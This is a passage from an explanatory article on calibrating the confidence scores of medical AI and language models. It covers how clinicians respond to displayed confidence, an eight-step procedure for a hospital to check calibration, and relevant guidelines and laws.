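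At the stricter limit of 10%, no shared cut-off qualified in the main experiments, although cut-offs for single models kept up to 26.9% of SLAKE answers. At 5%, no cut-off qualified in any of 462 attempts, whether for one model or for all five.

The study also confirms that a low ECE is a poor guide to how many answers a model can safely give alone. On SLAKE, the measure with the lowest ECE (0.031) certified 7.6% of answers. Two simple measures based on token probabilities, which aren't probabilities of being right, certified 11.5%. The share certified depends on how few errors there are among the most confident answers, but ECE and AUROC also average over the less confident ones.

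If a hospital chooses the lowest cut-off that keeps errors below 20% on its labelled examples, the error rate on new questions may still be higher than 20%. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose cut-offs this way for single models, that happened in 409 of 778 cases. With certified cut-offs, it happened in 1 of 210. The certified method accepts fewer answers because it allows for chance variation in a small sample.

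Like those of conformal prediction, these guarantees don't apply to any single answer, and they lapse if the scanners, patients or types of question change. The new questions in this study were often about images that also appeared in the labelled questions, and the method gives weaker guarantees for new images. When the researchers allowed for this on SLAKE, the 37.6% fell to 30.6%, and the existing measures certified nothing. A hospital would also need labels from its own clinicians, because a language model judged which answers were correct in this study, and it would need new labels after every substantial change.

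## Experiments with clinicians who see a confidence figure

Recalibrating a confidence score helps the patient only if her doctor makes a better decision with the new figure. A doctor who reads "malignant, 67% confidence" already has an opinion about the nodule, so the figure's effect depends partly on how good that opinion is.

### How well clinicians judge probabilities

Clinicians often overestimate how likely a disease is. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 553 practitioners estimated probabilities for five written cases. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same cases, 100 times each (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023). The table compares some of the median estimates with reference values from the scientific literature.

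| Case | Reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before testing | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Pneumonia, after a negative test | 10–19% | 50% | 25% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive test | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, after a positive test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary tract infection, after a positive test | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Arithmetic problem about an invented test, positive result | 2% | 95% | 2% |

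Experience made little difference to the pneumonia estimates. Before testing, the median was 80% among residents (doctors in specialist training) and 85% among attending physicians, who have finished that training. GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' before testing and after negative results, partly because its answers varied less. After positive results, it was more accurate than the clinicians in only two of the five cases. In the urinary case, the question referred to an infection, but the patient had bacteria in her urine without symptoms, which some clinicians noticed and GPT-4 missed.

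A doctor who already thinks a patient has an 80% chance of pneumonia has no reason to question software that reports an inflated 80%, and she may mistake a calibrated 35% for an error.

Clinicians can also be too sure of their own diagnoses. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes an experiment in which 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians judged whether bone X-rays showed a tumour. On the hard cases, about 37% of their answers were right, but their confidence was about 80%. Random guessing would have been right about half the time. However, if the researchers classed cases as hard because many participants got them wrong, low accuracy on those cases was inevitable.

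The gap was smaller for ten melanoma cases in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, where participants were right 62.8% of the time and their confidence averaged 69.2%. Even so, in 12.1% of answers they missed the melanoma and recommended doing nothing.

Doctors who can judge their own accuracy may benefit more from AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed Collab-CXR, a public dataset in which 227 radiologists gave probabilities for findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more with AI. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training doctors to judge their own accuracy would help them improve more with AI.

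### What "possible" and "likely" mean

Radiologists usually express confidence in words, and the choice of word affects treatment. According to MIT News, a doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" may order a CT scan, while one who reads "likely pneumonia" may start antibiotics immediately.

In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) checked such phrases against 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, using the CT report as the reference standard. They used a survey of radiologists to give each phrase a range of probabilities instead of a single number, because people understand the same phrase differently. "Consistent with" mostly meant 90% to 100%, while the range for "may represent" was wide and centred on 50%.

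Measured this way, radiologists were overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". They also tended to be underconfident about common findings, such as a partly collapsed lung, and overconfident about ambiguous ones, such as infection. But every patient in the study had both an X-ray and a CT scan. If doctors order a CT after a "possible" finding mainly when they have other reasons to suspect disease, the disease will be more common among these patients than among everyone whose report says "possible".

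The researchers also calculated which phrases radiologists should replace. For example, radiologists should write "may" instead of "likely" when reporting fluid in the lungs. Following this advice would have improved calibration, but nobody has tested whether radiologists can or will follow it.

Language models may be better calibrated when they express confidence in words rather than percentages. On general science questions, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.18 with percentages and 0.07 with phrases, at about the same accuracy. However, GPT-4o also chose the number each phrase stood for, and a doctor might understand "likely" differently.

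### Confidence shown with right and wrong advice

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), the clearest experiment on displayed confidence, tested 272 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, rather than clinicians. Participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. One group worked without a model. The other four groups saw predictions from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and each group got different information about its reliability. The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that four had misleadingly high confidence and four had suitably low confidence.

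The last three columns show the odds that participants followed the model's advice, relative to the group that saw only the prediction.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Advice right | Advice wrong, high confidence | Advice wrong, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
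| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

If someone would follow wrong advice 80% of the time without a confidence score, seeing a high score would raise that to about 92%, and seeing a low score would lower it to about 71%. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the scores did little to reduce overreliance (following wrong advice) overall. Nearly all of the improvement came from participants following correct advice more often.

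The cancellation depended on having equal numbers of high-confidence and low-confidence errors. If nine in ten errors had carried high confidence, the same person would have followed wrong advice about 90% of the time instead of 80%. Many language models in the exam tests made most of their errors with high confidence, so showing their scores could well increase overreliance.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article in a medical journal, is based on this experiment. Its abstract draws lessons for physicians but doesn't mention that the 272 participants were members of the public judging incomes. It also describes the accuracy for similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original results, this information made people more likely to follow such errors than seeing the prediction alone. The increase was smaller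 than with confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Signals that make advice persuasive

Experiments with doctors show a similar pattern, though most did not vary the confidence score independently. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases, first alone and then with suggestions and written reasons from a language model. Some suggestions came from GPT-5, which used radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. Others came from GPT-4o, which received only the images and the patient's details and was right 27% of the time.

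High model confidence was associated with 3.8 times the odds of what the researchers call "adequate interaction", which seems to mean accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. But the model may have been more confident when it was right or the case was easy, so the result doesn't show that displaying confidence helps. It also doesn't separate confident errors from confident correct answers.

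The study does separate right suggestions from wrong ones when it looks at the quality of the model's written reasons. With better reasons, the odds that readers rejected a right suggestion fell by 21%, but the odds that they accepted a wrong one rose by 71%. In one case, the model misclassified a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung's lining as a sarcoma but gave a good explanation, and four of five readers accepted the error.

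Citations can have the same double effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the answer, which was a useful clue because supported answers were right more often. The table shows what happened when the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right. Its last row comes from another experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

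| Advice | Wrong doctors who adopted right advice | Right doctors who resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sources seemed to support it | 77% | 35% |
| Sources did not seem to support it | 34% | 92% |
| Separate web-based experiment | 10% | 86% |

The 35% and 92% come from only 23 and 25 decisions, and the physicians themselves judged which answers counted as supported, but the difference is large. The dermatologists in the last row had the opposite problem, underreliance. They rarely followed wrong advice, but they ignored nine in ten suggestions that would have corrected their mistakes. A persuasive confidence score might have helped them if it was high mainly when the advice was right.

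### When the software reports nothing

Software can also mislead by failing to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial product. The product scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 but showed only scores of 10 or more.

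When the product missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and eye tracking showed that they looked at these images less closely. When the product falsely marked images of healthy patients, the share of these patients whom readers correctly cleared unexpectedly rose from 21% to 39%. For one healthy woman, whose images carried scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, the number of readers who wanted further tests fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them, but every reader worked without AI first, so familiarity with the images could also have contributed.

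### Novices and experts

Less experienced clinicians follow wrong advice more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the later ones.

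AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a smaller difference. Pesapane and colleagues secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's rating before giving their own, the least experienced followed the altered ratings in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. The overall rate roughly halved when radiologists also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But the study had only six radiologists, and all six saw the heatmaps in the last round, when they had the most practice.

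Song and colleagues likewise found that greater expertise nearly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. Model confidence also affected experts less.

AI can change how sure clinicians feel even when it doesn't change their diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence level in 19.2% of readings after seeing AI results, but their rating of the mammogram in only 9.7%. The study had no group that looked again without AI, so some of the change may come from the second look.

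*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* compared how confident students, general dentists and dental radiologists were in their right and wrong answers about early tooth decay. With AI, confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. The difference between the two shrank among students and general dentists, so their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Dental radiologists kept a clearer difference.

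### Does showing confidence reduce overreliance?

Some researchers recommend showing confidence scores to reduce overreliance on AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier medical research in which AI advice with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without them, and adds that showing uncertainty can reduce overreliance if developers do it carefully. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* warns that AI assistance can lead to serious diagnostic errors and also recommends showing confidence. But it notes that a dedicated long-term study would be needed to learn how showing confidence affects pathologists in training.

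*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts nine blood-cell predictions with uncertainty scores, and concluded that the scores alone can't counter confident errors. Five people are too few to measure an effect, but the reasoning is sound, because clinicians get no warning of an error when the score wrongly indicates certainty. Pesapane goes further, saying that a confident algorithm "can also make an error more persuasive".

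The income experiment supports both views, each for a different kind of error. Showing confidence is most likely to help when a model gives most of its errors low scores and when doctors would otherwise ignore good advice. Feedback may also help, since participants in that experiment learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas doctors seldom do. The risk is greatest when most errors have high scores and the reader lacks the expertise to notice them.

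### From experiments to hospitals

Most of these experiments used a far higher share of difficult cases or wrong advice than doctors would see in a hospital. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane's study showed cancer, and Song's cases came from a teaching collection. The accuracy figures compare readers' answers with known diagnoses, so they don't show whether patients fared better. None of the experiments tested whether doctors make different decisions when they see recalibrated scores instead of a model's original ones.

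Correlations from larger datasets can also exaggerate the effect of a score. In a University of Saskatchewan research summary, Patel reports that radiologists in Collab-CXR had 15.7 times the odds of recommending treatment or follow-up when the AI's confidence was above the median. But sicker patients get higher scores, and radiologists would recommend follow-up for many of them anyway. The experiment also assigned cases at random to be read with or without AI. In its main design, described in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of four conditions. Patel found that the odds of recommending treatment or follow-up were only 12% higher with AI alone than with the patient's history alone.

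Reliance can also change over years, which a short experiment can't capture. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking it as carefully.

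## How to check calibration in one hospital

A hospital can check how far its doctors should trust a program's scores by comparing the scores with its own patients' diagnoses. The procedure below does this for the lung software, using the 1,000 invented patients from the section on measuring calibration. It follows the usual order of an external validation study, which *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes: collecting good data, measuring the model's performance, then judging whether the model is clinically useful.

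### Step 1: Question the vendor

The hospital should put these questions to the vendor in writing:

- Does the number refer to a named disease or to whichever answer the model chose, and is it meant as a probability?
- What share of the training patients had the disease, and did the developers rebalance the data?
- Did anyone calibrate the scores afterwards? If so, on how many patients, and from which hospitals?
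- How did the developers establish who had the disease?
- How often does the software change, and will the hospital hear about it beforehand?

An American vendor should have most of the answers on file, because the FDA asks for much of the same information in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guideline on applications to market AI devices. This includes the source and size of the training data, the method of establishing the true diagnosis, and "an explanation of any calibration of the model output". *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for judging prediction models, also includes the question about rebalancing, namely whether developers who rebalanced their data recalibrated the model afterwards.

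Suppose the lung vendor replies that the score is the probability of cancer, that half of the training patients had cancer, and that nobody adjusted the scores. About 29% of the hospital's own patients have cancer, so the prevalence formula lowers our patient's 67% to about 45%. The team can then test whether about 45% of patients who score near 67% have cancer. If the vendor refuses to answer, the team can still check calibration, because the check needs only scores and diagnoses.

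### Step 2: Fix the version and the settings

The result will apply only to the version the hospital tests. In the United States, a vendor can update its device without a new application each time if the FDA has already accepted its plan for changes, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The team should therefore record the version number, every setting and the scanner protocol. American devices also carry a unique identifier, and the FDA requires a new one for each new version.

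If the vendor won't postpone updates until the study is over, the hospital can keep the original images, run the new version on them, and have a second set of scores for the same patients within days.

### Step 3: Record the scores first

The study should include every patient for whom doctors will use the score, in order of arrival. For the lung software, that might be every adult with a newly discovered solid nodule. The study should exclude patients with a known cancer because they would inflate the disease rate, as patients with an earlier diagnosis did at Cleveland Clinic.

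Ideally, the software stores each score where the treating doctors can't see it. Otherwise a high score leads to more tests, which find more cancers. Each patient should count once, even if she has several nodules or scans.

A faster option is to run the software on scans from two years ago, whose outcomes the hospital already knows. This works if the team selects the patients without looking at their diagnoses and the vendor confirms that none of the scans were in its training data.

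### Step 4: Establish every patient's diagnosis

For lung patients who had a biopsy or operation, the reference standard could be the pathologist's report. For the other lung patients, it could be a year of scans without growth. The team should write this rule down in advance, including what to do about inconclusive biopsies. Whoever makes the final diagnosis shouldn't know the score. A pathologist who has seen "malignant, 90%" may be more likely to call a borderline sample cancer, which would make the software look better than it is.

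The largest errors come from patients who never had a full set of tests. Of the 200 patients with a score of 20%, 20 have cancer. Suppose doctors biopsy only the 50 who look most suspicious, find 14 cancers, and send the other 150 home, including six with cancer.

| How the team counts | Cancers | Patients | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the untested patients | 14 | 50 | 28% |
| Treats the untested patients as healthy | 14 | 200 | 7% |
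| Follows up everyone | 20 | 200 | 10% |

The score of 20% is really twice the true frequency, but it looks too low if you leave out the untested patients and nearly three times the true frequency if you count them as healthy. The bias is usually worst at low scores, where doctors order the fewest tests, so it also distorts the calibration slope. Leaving out the untested patients tends to make the slope too low, and counting them as healthy tends to make it too high.

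*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* advises giving every patient the reference standard if possible, and otherwise a sensible substitute. Nobody should have a needle biopsy of the lung just for a calibration study, but a follow-up scan is a reasonable substitute.

If the hospital can't follow up everyone, it can follow up a random sample. Suppose it recalls 50 of the 150 untested patients and finds two cancers. Each recalled patient stands for three, so the estimate for all 150 is six cancers, and the total comes to 20 out of 200, which is correct. A different sample could easily have given a wrong total, because two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 14%. The sample should therefore be as large as the hospital can manage.

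### Step 5: Choose the number of patients

The older rule of thumb is to include at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it. It builds on work such as *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, ideally 200. At a prevalence of 29%, the lung clinic would need about 700 patients to include 200 with cancer.

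Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that no fixed sample size suits every model, because precision also depends on how widely the scores are spread. They simulated tests of a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. The simulated model was perfectly calibrated, so any deviation from the diagonal came from chance.

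| Patients | Patients who deteriorated | Spread of the calibration curves at most scores |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20–25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15–20 |
| 949 | 408 | 5–15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5–10 |

With only 100 patients in all, the observed frequency at a score of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%.

Their alternative is to set a maximum width for each measure's confidence interval, calculate how many patients each measure requires, and use the largest number. For the COVID-19 model, the AUROC required 347 patients, the O:E ratio 423 and the calibration slope 949. If 5% of patients are likely to have missing data, the required sample rises from 949 to 999. The team has to supply the expected prevalence, AUROC and spread of scores, which a small pilot study can provide. The pilot patients can count towards the final total.

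A free package called pmvalsampsize does the calculation in R or Stata. (The command printed in the article sets the width of the O:E interval to 0.12, but the text and the result of 423 correspond to 0.22. Anyone who copies the command should get about 1,400 instead.)

The formula for the O:E ratio is simple enough to use by hand. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) give it, along with the longer one for the slope, in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*:

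standard error of ln(O:E ratio) = √[(1 − prevalence) ÷ (number of patients × prevalence)]

Using the slope formula, we estimate that the lung clinic needs about 660 patients for an interval 0.3 wide. This assumes that its scores are well calibrated and have the same spread as in our example.

None of these totals ensures a precise answer for patients like ours. To learn the disease rate among patients who score near 67% to within 5 percentage points, the team needs

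n = 1.96² × 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 340

patients with such scores. A fifth of the lung patients score near 67%, so the hospital would need 1,700 patients in total. With 1,000, it has 200 near that score and a margin of about 6.5 points. That is enough to tell 67% from 40%, though not from 63%, and our hospital settles for it.

Fewer patients may be enough if the only question is whether using the model leads to better decisions at one threshold. In their COVID-19 example, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that answering this question took considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely. For a rare disease, one hospital may not have even that many patients and would then have to pool its data with other hospitals.

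### Step 6: Calculate the results, with intervals

A year later, the hospital has its 1,000 diagnoses and can draw the calibration plot, with a confidence band. It can also calculate these figures:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Calibration intercept | −1.08 | −1.25 to −0.91 |
| Calibration slope | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.98 |
| Frequency of cancer at a score of 67% | 40% | 33% to 47% |

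The intervals for the O:E ratio and the intercept are far from the ideal values of 1 and 0, so chance can't explain the overestimation. The evidence that the scores are too extreme is weaker, because the interval for the slope nearly reaches 1. The 45% predicted from the vendor's answers lies within the last interval, so the balanced training data could account for most of the error.

The team should then repeat the analysis for a few subgroups that it chose before seeing the data, such as women, smokers and patients scanned on the older machine. If it checks twenty subgroups, it should expect about one to look unusual by chance. Estimates for small subgroups are also imprecise. With 250 patients, an O:E ratio of 0.65 has an interval from about 0.53 to 0.79, so the team could detect only a large difference between two groups of that size.

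### Step 7: Judge the scores at the decision threshold

The results so far show how wrong the scores are, but not whether the errors would lead to worse decisions. Net benefit measures this. It counts the patients whom the model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts those whom it wrongly selects, weighted by how much harm the doctors think unnecessary treatment does. For a decision threshold t and n patients:

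net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the weight t ÷ (1 − t) is one-ninth, the same nine-to-one trade-off as before. Van Calster and colleagues calculate the net benefit of ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours, at this threshold. Among 894 women, it selected 414 with a malignant tumour and 164 with a benign one:

414 ÷ 894 − (164 ÷ 894) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.44

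This is as good as finding 44 malignant tumours per 100 women with no unnecessary extensive operations. To interpret the figure, the team needs to compare it with the two strategies that need no model. Giving nobody the extensive operation has a net benefit of 0. Giving it to everyone has a net benefit of 0.43, because nearly half of these women had a malignant tumour.

ADNEX's advantage over giving every woman the extensive operation is therefore small. It spared 296 women an unnecessary extensive operation but missed 20 malignant tumours. If nine unnecessary operations count as much as one missed tumour, sparing the 296 women is equivalent to finding about 33 tumours, which leaves a net gain equivalent to 13 tumours found among the 894 women. ADNEX was also better than both strategies at every other plausible threshold, from 5% to 40%.

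For the lung software, the answer depends on the decision. If doctors biopsy everyone with a score above 10%, the net benefit is 0.227, compared with 0.209 for a biopsy for everyone. The original scores are good enough for that purpose. But if doctors send everyone with a score above 65% straight to surgery, they operate on 400 patients, 180 of whom don't have cancer. At this threshold, each unnecessary operation cancels out 1.86 necessary ones:

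0.220 − 0.180 × (0.65 ÷ 0.35) = −0.11

Although this score has an AUROC of 0.82, the hospital would do better to send nobody straight to surgery than to follow it. After logistic recalibration, only the top group stays above 65%, and the net benefit rises to 0.03. That net benefit is a little optimistic, because it was measured on the same patients used to fit the recalibration.

### Step 8: Decide what doctors will see, then keep checking

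The team should agree in advance on which results would lead to which decision. A reasonable set of rules would be:

| Result of the check | Decision |
|---|---|
| Scores match the observed frequencies near the thresholds, including in the main subgroups | Show the score as a probability |
| Ranking is good but the frequencies are wrong, and there are enough cases to correct them | Recalibrate, test on new patients, then show the corrected score |
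| Ranking is good, but there are too few cases for a correction or the scores shift from scanner to scanner | Use the score only to decide which scans to read first |
| Ranking is poor | Hide the number |

The lung software belongs in the second row. The hospital fits the correction to its 1,000 patients and tests it on the next few hundred before any doctor sees a corrected score. Until then, the hospital can use the software's ranking to decide which cases radiologists read first.

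After that, the hospital needs to keep comparing expected with observed cases. Suppose the clinic sees 250 patients in a quarter and their corrected scores add up to 72 expected cancers. If the scores are still calibrated, the actual number will usually be between 60 and 84. A count of 95 would be a good reason to investigate. The hospital also has to keep following up some patients with low scores, or the bias from step 4 will return as soon as doctors start acting on the scores.

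Some diagnoses take a year, so this check can detect a problem very late. The average score and the share of patients above each threshold are available immediately, and a sudden change in either is a warning. These figures would have revealed the effect of the upgrade that tripled the recall rate in the British breast screening programme long before anyone knew which women had cancer. A new scanner, a software update or a change in who refers patients should each prompt a new check.

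### Changes for a language model

The same steps work for a language model, but the hospital has to settle several more things in advance.

The simplest approach is to ask the model for the probability of one named disease in every patient, because the team can analyse the answers like any other score. If doctors will ask the model open questions, someone has to judge whether each free-text answer is right. For a patient with adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, "lung cancer" might count as right or as too vague. Two clinicians should judge the answers using written rules, without seeing the model's confidence. With open questions, the result describes how well calibrated the model's confidence in its answers is across all diagnoses, which may differ from its calibration for lung cancer.

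Changing the prompt can change the scores, so the exact wording, the patient record's format and the randomness setting are all part of the version being tested. If doctors type their own questions, a test of one fixed prompt is weak evidence about the scores they will see, so the hospital should build the tested prompt into its system.

If the score is the share of repeated runs that agree, the team has to keep the number of runs fixed. Ten runs on each of 100 patients still give a sample size of 100, because all the runs on one patient are checked against the same true diagnosis.

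**Scores of 0% and 100%.** Language models often output 100%, whose log odds are infinite, so the calibration intercept and slope can't be calculated. The team can replace 100% with 99.5% and 0% with 0.5% if it decides this beforehand and reports how many scores it changed. The O:E ratio can be calculated without replacing any scores.

**Silent updates.** A vendor may replace the model behind a chat window without changing its name. The contract should guarantee a fixed version and notice of any change. The hospital can also run the same 50 old cases every week to detect changes. It should first run them several times in one day to see how much the scores vary by chance. If the scores later shift by more than that, something has changed, and the team can run the new model on the stored records of all the study's patients. Because those patients' diagnoses are already known, the team can repeat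 the calibration check without waiting another year.

### What guidelines and laws ask for

Nearly everything that regulators and researchers have written specifically about calibrated scores is advice.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a guideline on what researchers should report about a prediction model. Riley and colleagues note that its 2015 predecessor already recommended reporting calibration and explaining how the study size was determined. TRIPOD+AI keeps both recommendations and adds confidence intervals and results for key subgroups. It covers only reporting, so an article can comply with it while reporting that a model is very poorly calibrated.

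PROBAST+AI goes further by assessing whether a study's methods were sound. Of its 34 questions, 18 concern the evaluation of a finished model. One is whether the researchers measured performance appropriately, with calibration, discrimination and net benefit given as examples. Others are whether the sample was large enough, and whether researchers who had rebalanced their data tested the model on data that had not been rebalanced. Moons and colleagues intend the checklist for researchers and for clinicians deciding whether to buy or use a model. Neither guideline is legally binding, but a hospital can require compliance in its contract with a vendor.

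In the United States, binding labelling regulations require a prescription device to come with directions that let a licensed practitioner use it safely and for its intended purpose. The FDA's draft guideline, which is non-binding and marked "not for implementation", covers what this means for an AI score. The FDA recommends that the label explain what the model's output means. As examples of performance measures for the label, it lists the AUROC, detection and false-alarm rates, predictive values and likelihood ratios, but no measure of calibration. It also asks vendors to explain "any calibration", but a vendor can meet this request by stating that there was none.

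The FDA plans to finalise this guideline in its 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. It also plans to draft advice on generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a non-binding discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

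Two binding European laws require accuracy in general terms, but neither sets a standard for calibrated probabilities. The medical device regulation of 2017 requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose. The AI Act of 2024 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, and their instructions must state the accuracy measures used.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products also don't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline last updated in October 2026). The reform also removes some double regulation (Wery, *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026), so a hospital should ask the vendor which of the Act's requirements will apply directly to the product.

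Under the Act, a system that meets the corresponding European standards is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements, so much of the detail will come from those standards. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared. Those still in preparation could require vendors to measure calibration, or let vendors choose which accuracy measures to use.
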